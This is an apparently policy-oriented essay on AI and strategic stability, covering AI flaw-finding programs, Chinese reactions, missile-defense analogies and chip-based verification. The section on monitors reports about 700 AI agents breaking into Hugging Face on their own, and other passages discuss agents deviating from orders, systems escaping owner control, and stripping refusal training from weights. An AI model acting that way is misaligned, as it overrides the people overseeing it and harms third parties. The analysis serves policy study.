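A well-documented case of hacking for defense comes from files that Edward Snowden leaked. After Chinese hackers repeatedly entered American networks in the 2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into five of the computers they worked from. According to Buchanan, the agency obtained the source code of their new tools and information on their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Intelligence like this helps defenders recognize and block attacks. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered the operation.

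Acting inside foreign networks became declared American policy in 2018, when the US Defense Department said it would "defend forward", or disrupt hostile cyber operations at their source. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes governments entering rival networks both to get warning of attacks and to prevent attacks they expect. Preventing an expected attack means interfering with computers that have not yet been used in one, and the people who run those computers will see the interference as an attack.

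### Finding a flaw to fix it

An organization can use an AI model to find and repair flaws in its own software without breaking into anyone else's systems. Unlike bars on the windows, Jervis's example of a harmless defense, this work could also help an attacker, because the same software usually runs on other people's computers and an engineer's description of a flaw contains much of what an attacker needs to exploit it.

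AI models have quickly become good at finding software flaws. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic also found that one of its models could turn a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, into a working attack. The attack would have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

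Repairing software can give a state a defense and a weapon at the same time. Suppose countries A and B run much of the same software, and A's AI model finds 100 serious flaws in it. On day 0, A's engineers have a fix for each flaw. A needs 30 days to install the fixes on its own networks, while B needs 60 days from the day it receives them.

| What A does | A is safe from | B is safe from | Time when only B is exposed |
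|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the fixes at once | Day 30 | Day 60 | 30 days |
| Repairs its own networks, then publishes | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |
| Keeps the flaws secret | Day 30 | Whenever B finds them itself | No fixed limit |

Even if A discloses everything immediately, it stays ahead for a month because it installs fixes faster. A also has a legitimate reason to wait, since anyone can study a published fix to work out the flaw behind it, and publishing at once would expose A's own networks for 30 days. If A waits, B cannot tell whether A is being careful or planning to use the extra time to attack.

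A secret stock of flaws runs out sooner if B is better at finding them. If B finds and repairs 5 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 54 of the 100 are still open after a year. If B uses a model that raises the rate to 30 percent, only one or two are still open.

A could also report 95 of the 100 flaws and keep five. If each flaw gives A a one in five chance of getting into any particular network in B, A is practically certain to get in with all 100 and still has a 67 percent chance with five. Scrapping 95 percent of a missile shield would have a much greater effect. With only 10 of its 200 interceptors, A could have stopped about five of B's 30 surviving warheads. So B has good reason to be grateful for the 95 reports, but it can learn little from them about whether A can still get in.

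The example makes secret repair look easier than it is. If a company sells the same program in both countries, A normally has to wait for the company's fix, which also goes to customers in B. But A could repair its own copies of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. It could also leave the flaws in place and block attempts to exploit them. Buchanan describes NSA documents about an automated system that blocks hostile traffic before it reaches protected networks. If only A uses a program, repairing it protects A without giving it a way to attack B.

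### Project Glasswing

The main real-world case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic said the program, Project Glasswing, was for defense, but the model could also carry out attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

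About 50 organizations had access at first. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it had merged the program with another for security professionals and created three levels of access, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

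By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself and reported flaws to the people who maintain the code, who are often volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones.

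| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a fix rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Not all of these are real dangers. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they checked, but this figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Most of the reports went to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

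VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are flaws Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Both counts understate what the program has fixed because they exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

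Fixing flaws is slower than finding them because people still do much of the work. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. AI cannot yet do all of that work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but left others open.

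As a result, Anthropic, an American company, and its reviewers hold descriptions of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used around the world. The flaws are unrepaired because there are too few maintainers, not because anyone plans an attack, but a spy agency would want the same list. Anthropic says its procedure sends the findings to outside reviewers and maintainers. A Chinese official cannot check that they go nowhere else, and will have noticed that the company worked with the US government on expanding the program.

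There is little sign so far that anyone has misused the findings. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. That is reassuring about criminals but less so about governments, because a careful spy agency would prefer unpublished flaws.

### What China has said

Chinese reactions began within days. On April 17 the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) reported that people in the industry were calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". The newspaper saw a threat, but also expected China's leading security companies to gain from the need for Chinese models. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon.

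The most authoritative statement came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the journal of China's internet regulator. He called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig, 2026) and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws in bulk and automatically link them into complete attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

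Chen had other reasons to raise the alarm. In the article, Chen lists six risks from AI, beginning with threats to the Communist Party's political control, and complains about foreign export controls and closed software. The article does not mention China's own hacking. But Western intelligence services gave a similar warning in June about how such models could affect cyber conflict, so Chen's technical claim is more than propaganda.

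Chen worried that American models would find ways into Chinese systems, not that American systems would become too secure for China to threaten. That fear is easier to justify than the second, and it doesn't depend on the reasoning that made missile defense look dangerous. These statements also don't show how worried Chinese officials really are. Historians could check Soviet claims about SDI against Katayev's papers, but China has opened no such records on Mythos.

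China's response so far includes some imitation. The security company 360 presented a model that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos", according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. Zhou said that the model had found 3,432 flaws, that the government had confirmed 105 of them, and that the model was 20 to 30 percent less capable than its American counterparts. The company may well have exaggerated to win customers, as Soviet missile designers did to win funds. An American official reading the announcement could still wonder what the Chinese government had done with the 105 flaws.

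### How far does the comparison with missile defense go?

Cyber defense, like missile defense, worries a rival most when the defender can also attack. A country with secure networks but no hackers gives its rival little to fear. A country with both can break into the rival's power grid with less fear that the rival will do the same. American planners might worry in the same way about China if it secured its networks first.

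But cyber conflict has no good equivalent of the secure retaliatory force. B can tell A that it has submarines without revealing where they are, but it cannot prove that it has a way into A's power grid without helping A to close it. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, said that a cyber capability is "very easy to defend against" once the other side knows much about it. Each side must therefore guess what the other could still do after being attacked.

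This makes AI cyber defense less threatening than a missile shield in one way, because it does not upset a balance that anyone relied on. A country that suffered a catastrophic cyberattack could also retaliate with bombs or missiles, unless AI had made those vulnerable too. But a secret way into a network is easier to lose than a missile in a silo. If B is about to install 95 fixes, A may lose access that it spent years building, which gives A a reason to use it early in a crisis. Lohn examines several common propositions about cyber conflict, including that cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons.

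Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more is also unsettled. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker, nine that it favors the defender, and 48 claims about its general nature from Jervis and two colleagues. He found that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, and that no single answer held for all of cyber conflict.

AI cyber capabilities are also harder to observe than missile defenses. Satellites could check the ABM Treaty's limits on radars, but they can't show whether a data center's operators are looking for software flaws to repair or to exploit. The operators can switch from one to the other without building anything, which would be faster than expanding a limited missile defense into a nationwide one.

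Private companies own the models, so a rival has to judge the companies' intentions as well as their government's. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export-control rules. Dozens of security experts protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026). Foreign governments could see that Washington might decide who uses such tools, whatever a company had promised about access.

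### Reassurance through disclosure

Sharing a missile defense, as Reagan offered to do, could help a rival defeat it, but a country that has already installed a software fix can share it without weakening its own networks. The rival also becomes safer. Many of the fixes from Anthropic's scans are for programs such as Linux and OpenSSL, which run on servers in both China and the United States.

In the invented example, publishing at once cuts A's one-sided advantage to 30 days, and the advantage would disappear if B could install the fixes as fast as A. Publication puts countries and companies that are slow to install fixes at risk, because attackers can learn from a fix and strike those who don't yet have it. The software industry usually compromises by publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix is ready if that comes sooner. A government that followed this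 rule would limit how long it could use a flaw before others learned of it.

A rival would also want some proof that the owner follows the rule. Anthropic's ledger offers partial proof by using hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing a single letter changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash. The company posts a finding's hash while the details are still secret. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one posted earlier (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outsiders can also see how many entries stay sealed and for how long, which is a little like counting launchers.

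But the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, compared with 37,966 possible flaws, because it covers only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In the example, B could use such a ledger to check the 95 flaws that A disclosed, but not to find the other five. A ledger is more useful for helping a company show it is honest than for catching a government that has decided to hide something.

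Wide access to the models would reassure rivals more. If B had a model as good as A's, it could find the five hidden flaws itself, and A's stock of them would lose its usefulness within months. But B could also use the model to look for flaws in A's networks, a risk that exists even with models already on sale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. In May the company had said that neither it nor any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos.

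Keeping such models from rivals may only delay their access. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the United States will soon lose its lead in finding flaws whether or not it shares anything, and how quickly each country can repair them will matter more.

A company can share what a model finds without sharing the model. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered free, regular scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Chinese developers of open-source software would reveal little by accepting a scan, since anyone can already read their code. But to have an American model check the software that runs China's power stations and banks, Beijing would have to hand over the code and trust an American company with a list of its weaknesses.

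## Could AI produce a shield that rivals would fight to prevent?

Chinese officials worry that American AI models will find ways into Chinese networks, but no country counts on its networks to guarantee its survival, as nuclear powers count on their retaliatory forces. Some writers think a country far enough ahead in AI could take that guarantee away from its rivals, and that the rivals might go to war to stop it.

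The argument has four steps:

1. One country builds AI far more capable than anyone else's.
2. The AI makes missile defense work, or finds the hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or both.
3. The country then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals without fear of retaliation.
4. Rivals see this coming and attack first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make all four claims in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their list of possible "superweapons" includes a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and an anti-missile system that ends a rival's ability to strike back. They expect some leaders would consider sabotage or attacks on data centers. They cite two precedents, neither of which led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet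 Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country with truly effective missile defense could strike first without fearing retaliation, even if some enemy missiles survived. A leading power, and not just a weaker rival, might therefore attack while it still had the upper hand if it expected others to develop such defenses. They also think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Under the ABM Treaty, rivals could expect years of warning because large radars took so long to build. Rivals might get much less if AI sped up engineering and governments still made decisions at their usual pace.

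### What better software could improve

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt the second step. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, they went through the ways a country might remove a rival's ability to retaliate. AI could help with each, but much of the work is not a software problem.

| Task | What better software could do | What it could not quickly supply |
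|---|---|---|
| **Finding submarines** | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites | Sensors and underwater drones across the oceans, including hostile waters |
| **Finding mobile launchers** | Search images faster than analysts can, and narrow the area to attack | A continuous view of launchers that hide in tunnels and under netting |
| **Stopping warheads** | Predict their paths, recognize decoys and assign interceptors | Interceptors, rockets to launch them, data on real decoys, and realistic tests |

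Recognizing decoys could matter more than the rest of the middle column. In the invented example, nine decoys per warhead let 20 of country B's 30 surviving warheads through. If software could pick out every real warhead, the same 200 interceptors would again let through only about 0.5 on average. Against B's full force of 1,500 warheads, the interceptors could still stop no more than about 100, so the improvement would matter mainly after a first strike. Rivals might also be unable to see the improvement. Winter-Levy pointed out that other countries would notice thousands of new sensors or interceptors, but might not notice better analysis of data a country already collects.

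Telling every warhead from every decoy would be hard, however. Machine-learning systems need examples, and rivals keep their decoys secret. Rivals could also alter their missile tests to mislead systems trained on the data. If a warhead inside a balloon looks the same as an empty balloon to every sensor the defender has, no software can tell them apart.

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, either. Suppose country B has 12 submarines at sea and country A's AI has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, there is still an 11 percent chance that at least one escapes, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. B can also make the search harder without advanced AI of its own by playing recordings of submarines underwater, covering roads with netting or building dummy launchers.

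Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out temporary advantages. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people usually realize, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the tracking was never good enough to make a first strike safe. Lalwani said that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion, since rivals might not have time to adapt.

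### Could AI make interceptors cheap?

AI might also make the hardware cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from intellectual work that AI could automate. At two rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country while its rivals' costs stayed the same. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, far more than the 7,800 in the Congressional Budget Office's model of Golden Dome.

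If AI did all the research and administration for free, the two companies would still have about 31 and 51 percent of their costs, so their products would be two or three times cheaper. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production. That may be possible, since an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand.

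Pimpale illustrates the effect with an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. If the price fell only tenfold, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and A would need about six interceptors for each extra warhead that survived a first strike. Decoys would raise that number. AI could greatly reduce the cost disadvantage of missile defense without eliminating it.

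Researchers at RAND have argued both for and against the idea that AI could bring a decisive advantage. In March 2025 one of them, Mitre, told the Senate that advanced AI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example was a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond with its own (The Washington Times, 2025). Six months later RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Mitre helped edit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites it among works suggesting that a decisive strategic advantage would be very hard to get, because the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below a disastrous level.

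### Fear of a shield that may never work

Much of the danger could come before anyone knows whether the sceptics are right. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought that automation might improve counterforce, but that it was more likely to "be seen to" improve it. They expected the countries most worried about their retaliatory forces to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. According to Government Executive (2018), participants in RAND workshops in 2017 thought a country might build more nuclear weapons or even strike first if AI made its existing ones easier to target.

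The sceptics' reassurance has the same drawback. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect retaliation to remain possible largely because threatened countries will respond, but they told 80,000 Hours that some responses are dangerous. Mobile launchers have more accidents when they drive faster, and a government that fears for its communications may let junior officers launch weapons. Pimpale adds that governments might rely more on launching on warning and target a rival's AI and chip industries, long before anyone finishes building the weapons they fear.

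### When would it make sense to attack first?

Attacking to prevent a future threat is a much bigger step than building decoys. Patell and Guest model the choice. Suppose B rates domination by A as a loss of 100, on any scale, and a war to stop A's AI program as a loss of 20. B does better to attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 ÷ 100, or 20 percent.

To reach the 20 percent threshold, B would have to be fairly sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that A is on course to get one, and that A is willing to use it against B. If B gives each an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of domination is 12.5 percent and B should wait. The model also assumes that the attack works. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the program, B's threshold doubles to 40 percent. In a war with a nuclear-armed A, B might lose 80 instead of 20, and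 it would need to be at least 80 percent sure of domination even if the attack were certain to succeed. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear program in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Sabotage is easier to justify than war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to begin with spies, hackers and well-placed or coerced insiders. They think the threat of sabotage will deter any country from trying to dominate the others, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If B loses only 2 by attempting sabotage, and the attempt works half the time, B's threshold is 4 percent. So even an uncertain future shield, which is a poor reason for war, could be a good enough reason for sabotage unless A is likely to treat sabotage as an act of war. Opinions differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end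 and a paper by Mitre and three colleagues at the low end.

Deterrence by sabotage also brings back the problem that the ABM Treaty addressed. The threat works only while data centers remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify them. A government might bury a data center to protect it from terrorists or an unrelated war, but a rival that relied on being able to disable it could see this as preparation for breakout. The rival would get some warning, because building underground can take three to five times as long as building above ground, but it would get much less if the government used AI to keep hackers out.

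### Demonstrating restraint

A could also try to reduce how likely B thinks A is to use its advantage. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so.

One way to reassure rivals is through costly signals, which are meant to prove sincerity or penalize a broken promise. A sacrifice that the United States makes regardless of what it does later would prove little, because a government secretly planning to dominate its rivals would gladly make the same sacrifice to avoid being attacked in the meantime. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in Patell and Guest's model it must at least equal what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Embarrassment at home or abroad is unlikely to be a large enough penalty.

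The United States could raise its own penalty for attacking a rival by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But an aggressive US government might seize them during the attack, and nobody knows how many chips it would need to keep abroad for the threat of losing them to deter it.

Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals. For example, American AI systems might lack the necessary abilities, or refuse to use them even when the government asked. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even that might not be enough, because a system that obeyed every rule could still help design an ordinary interceptor that worked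 without AI, or a successor AI without those rules.

Two problems affect nearly all these measures. The first, which Patell and Guest call power shift, is that AI could make the United States so much richer and stronger that a penalty that looks enormous today would later seem trivial. The second, type shift, is that a government's intentions can change. Suppose B is certain that A will gain the advantage, and each new administration in A has a 10 percent chance of being willing to use it. By the third administration, the chance that at least one would be willing reaches 27 percent, which is above B's original threshold. The Soviet diplomat Georgy Korniyenko raised the same difficulty in Geneva in 1985.

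Some measures that Washington could take soon have smaller flaws. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over sooner. New rules for secret AI weapons could reassure rivals, or lead them to conclude that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that the leader would try to dominate them. In the earlier example, if restraint lowered B's estimate of A's willingness to dominate from 50 to 20 percent, B's estimate of the chance of domination would fall from 12.5 to 5 percent. The restraint would need to last only until B caught up.

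In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes. Their plan includes a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter rivals' AI weapons. Rivals might find some of those countermeasures alarming too.

### Weapons that fire only in response

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in an attack. A weapon that could fire only in response to aggression could not carry out a first strike. Patell and Guest set three conditions for such weapons to reassure anyone:

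- Rivals must be confident that the limits are real, that the owner cannot remove them, and that it is not building replacements without them.
- The limited weapons must make up a large enough share of the owner's arsenal.
- Neither side can easily fool the trigger.

Missile interceptors, which already fire only in response, show why the second condition matters: their owner also has missiles with no such limit.

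The trigger is an even harder problem, because an owner planning to attack could feed it false evidence of an enemy strike, and an enemy could hide a real strike to keep the weapons locked. For a missile shield, the trigger would also have to determine who started the war, because a retaliating enemy's warheads look the same as those of an enemy that struck first.

Patell and Guest describe a related mechanism, automatic degradation, that could address this by disabling some of the owner's important assets if the owner struck first. If those assets included the interceptors, the shield would no longer help a first strike. But an enemy could try to trigger it by faking an American attack just before launching its own, and a faulty sensor could leave the country undefended. A government seems unlikely to accept that risk. Limits on location would be simpler, because the weapon would only have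 to detect its own location. A missile could disable itself over a rival's territory, for example, though the rival would still need proof that nobody could change the software.

### Guarantees built into chips

The proof might come from the chips that run the AI. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describes an AI chip with a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke agreed rules.

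A country could use such chips to support a promise that its AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie give highly advanced missile defense as an example of a technology to restrict, and note that a treaty could restrict it without special chips, as the ABM Treaty did. Unforeseen technologies are much harder to cover, because outsiders would have to monitor the country's entire research system. If AI running on these chips did most of the research, such monitoring might become possible, but it would be very intrusive.

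Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting the chips in weapons, so that an autonomous drone could prove that its AI would refuse to take part in an attack. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report, and they ask which strikes on an enemy's weapons would still count as defensive. The drone's designers would have to answer that question, which strategists have disputed since the 1960s.

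The technology may still need several years of development, according to a 2025 estimate that Patell and Guest cite. Rivals would then have to trust the design, perhaps by building it together or by each supplying part of it, and keep track of powerful chips made without it. Inspectors might take apart one in every thousand finished devices. This would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised device if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if someone had tampered with just one. A single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

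Governments would also have to want the guarantee. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would accept limits that help only its rivals. Patell and Guest answer that the leader benefits too if the limits prevent a war. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading country to prefer a promise about nuclear deterrents to any cap on its AI lead. Its rivals may prefer the cap and press for it while they still have influence. If they settle for the promise and someone later invents a threat it does not cover, they may be too weak by then to negotiate another.

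## Could AI safety tools alarm a rival?

Chips that prove what an AI system has been doing could reassure a rival, but a government asked to install them in its data centers might suspect they would be used to spy on it. Other AI safety tools could also alarm a rival. Developers build them mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, but some also make a powerful model more useful to its owner or harder for a rival to copy.

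Five kinds of AI safety tool matter most to this question. Developers train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is a large part of what they call alignment. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. They protect a model's weights, the numbers from training that anyone needs to run a copy. Governments may also come to use devices that check whether another country is keeping an AI agreement.

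Most of the fears these tools might cause are hypothetical. The clearest public objection so far came from China and concerned devices that check where chips are.

### Obedient models

A commander would hesitate to use a weapon that sometimes ignored orders. Suppose country A wants an AI agent to carry out a cyberattack with 100 steps, and at each step there is an independent 1 percent chance that the agent does something else. The agent would complete the attack as ordered only 37 percent of the time. If better training cut the chance of deviating at each step to 0.1 percent, that figure would rise to 90 percent, and A could rely on the agent even though the model was no cleverer than before.

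Country B has reason to worry about that improvement but also some reason to welcome it. The less reliable agent departs from its orders in 63 percent of operations, and some of those mistakes could damage networks that nobody meant to attack. An AI system that escaped its owner's control altogether might be as dangerous to B as to A.

Some alignment researchers have themselves argued that alignment methods can serve harmful ends. *Position* (2026) warns that the field is building "a Censor's Toolkit". It calls alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because whoever chooses a model's goals decides what the methods are for. The paper is about censorship, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that making AI easier to control may increase the risk that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Whether a particular method does so is an empirical question,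 and the paper calls for research into methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what the AI does. If such methods exist, they should also worry rivals less.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests from the public, such as requests for help attacking a power grid, might still carry them out for its owner. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this training. To be reassured, B would therefore need evidence that A had not changed the model since B last examined it.

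### Tests that also teach

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their models. A test can also provide a score to aim at. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The result warned defenders, but it would have been just as useful to someone choosing a model for an attack.

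Like the limits on interceptor tests that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1997, a ban on testing AI models might make commanders reluctant to rely on them. But it would be a poor way to reassure a rival, because companies would release models without knowing what they could do. If terrorists used one to make a pathogen, both countries would be in danger.

### Monitors and locks

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) includes this among the incidents that made calls for common safety standards more urgent. The next victim could be a Chinese company, so China has an interest in American firms watching their agents closely. But a military that can watch thousands of agents and stop any of them can risk sending more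 of them into an enemy's networks.

Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead. Suppose B needs 12 months to build a model as good as A's newest one, but could steal a copy in three. Good security extends A's lead from three months to 12. It also makes it harder for B's spies to learn what A's models can do, so B's planners have to guess and will probably guess too high. But the same security keeps models away from criminals, who could remove a model's refusals as easily as a government could.

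Chinese officials have already complained about something close to this. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry objected to losing a way to catch up, not to the prospect of an attack. Securing model weights would not stop distillation, which needs only the model's outputs.

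### A chip that might report home

Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for devices that check AI chips. The American think tank CNAS (2024) defines them as mechanisms built into data center hardware "to serve specific security and governance objectives". An early proposal for such a mechanism led to a public dispute with China in 2025.

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. In July the Trump administration's AI plan also recommended looking into location checks. On July 21 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain "backdoors", hidden access that would let a manufacturer control a device remotely. Ten days later China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain the risks of the H20, a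 chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

The regulator gave its reasons in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking, and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Fortune (2025) reported the summons the next day. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone control them remotely, and wrote in a separate statement that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

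The fear was reasonable, although the regulator identified no particular flaw in the H20. A chip that can report its location has to send a signal out of the building, and one that its maker could switch off would be a weapon in a crisis. China also had a commercial motive. The state security ministry recommended Chinese chips for sensitive jobs. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, a social media account linked to state television said in August that the H20 was not safe, but also that it was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which are complaints unrelated to spying.

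Supporters of the bill answer that it forbids the features China fears. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill explicitly rules out backdoors, kill switches and spyware. A Chinese buyer would still have to take this on trust, much as Russia could not see inside the launch cells at Deveselu.

Nvidia's reported private statements will not have helped. Its trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said in November that company representatives had privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The bill, which Congress was still considering for its annual defense legislation, offers options including tracking by signal and inspecting the buildings where the chips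 are supposed to be. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips unless the inspections were random or at short notice.

The bill is meant to enforce export controls, and China would gain nothing from the checks. Under a treaty between equals, China could check American chips too. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can see a checking device as a threat, but weaker evidence of how China would respond to a device that both sides used.

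### What governments have said about safety work

No government appears to have said publicly that a rival's AI safety research is preparation for an attack. The Soviet Union made that charge against the Strategic Defense Initiative within days of Reagan's speech announcing it. China has complained publicly that the United States uses talk of safety to keep China behind.

The complaint was loudest in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a worldwide slowdown in development of the most advanced AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". That reading had some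 basis, because Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to the computers needed for advanced AI.

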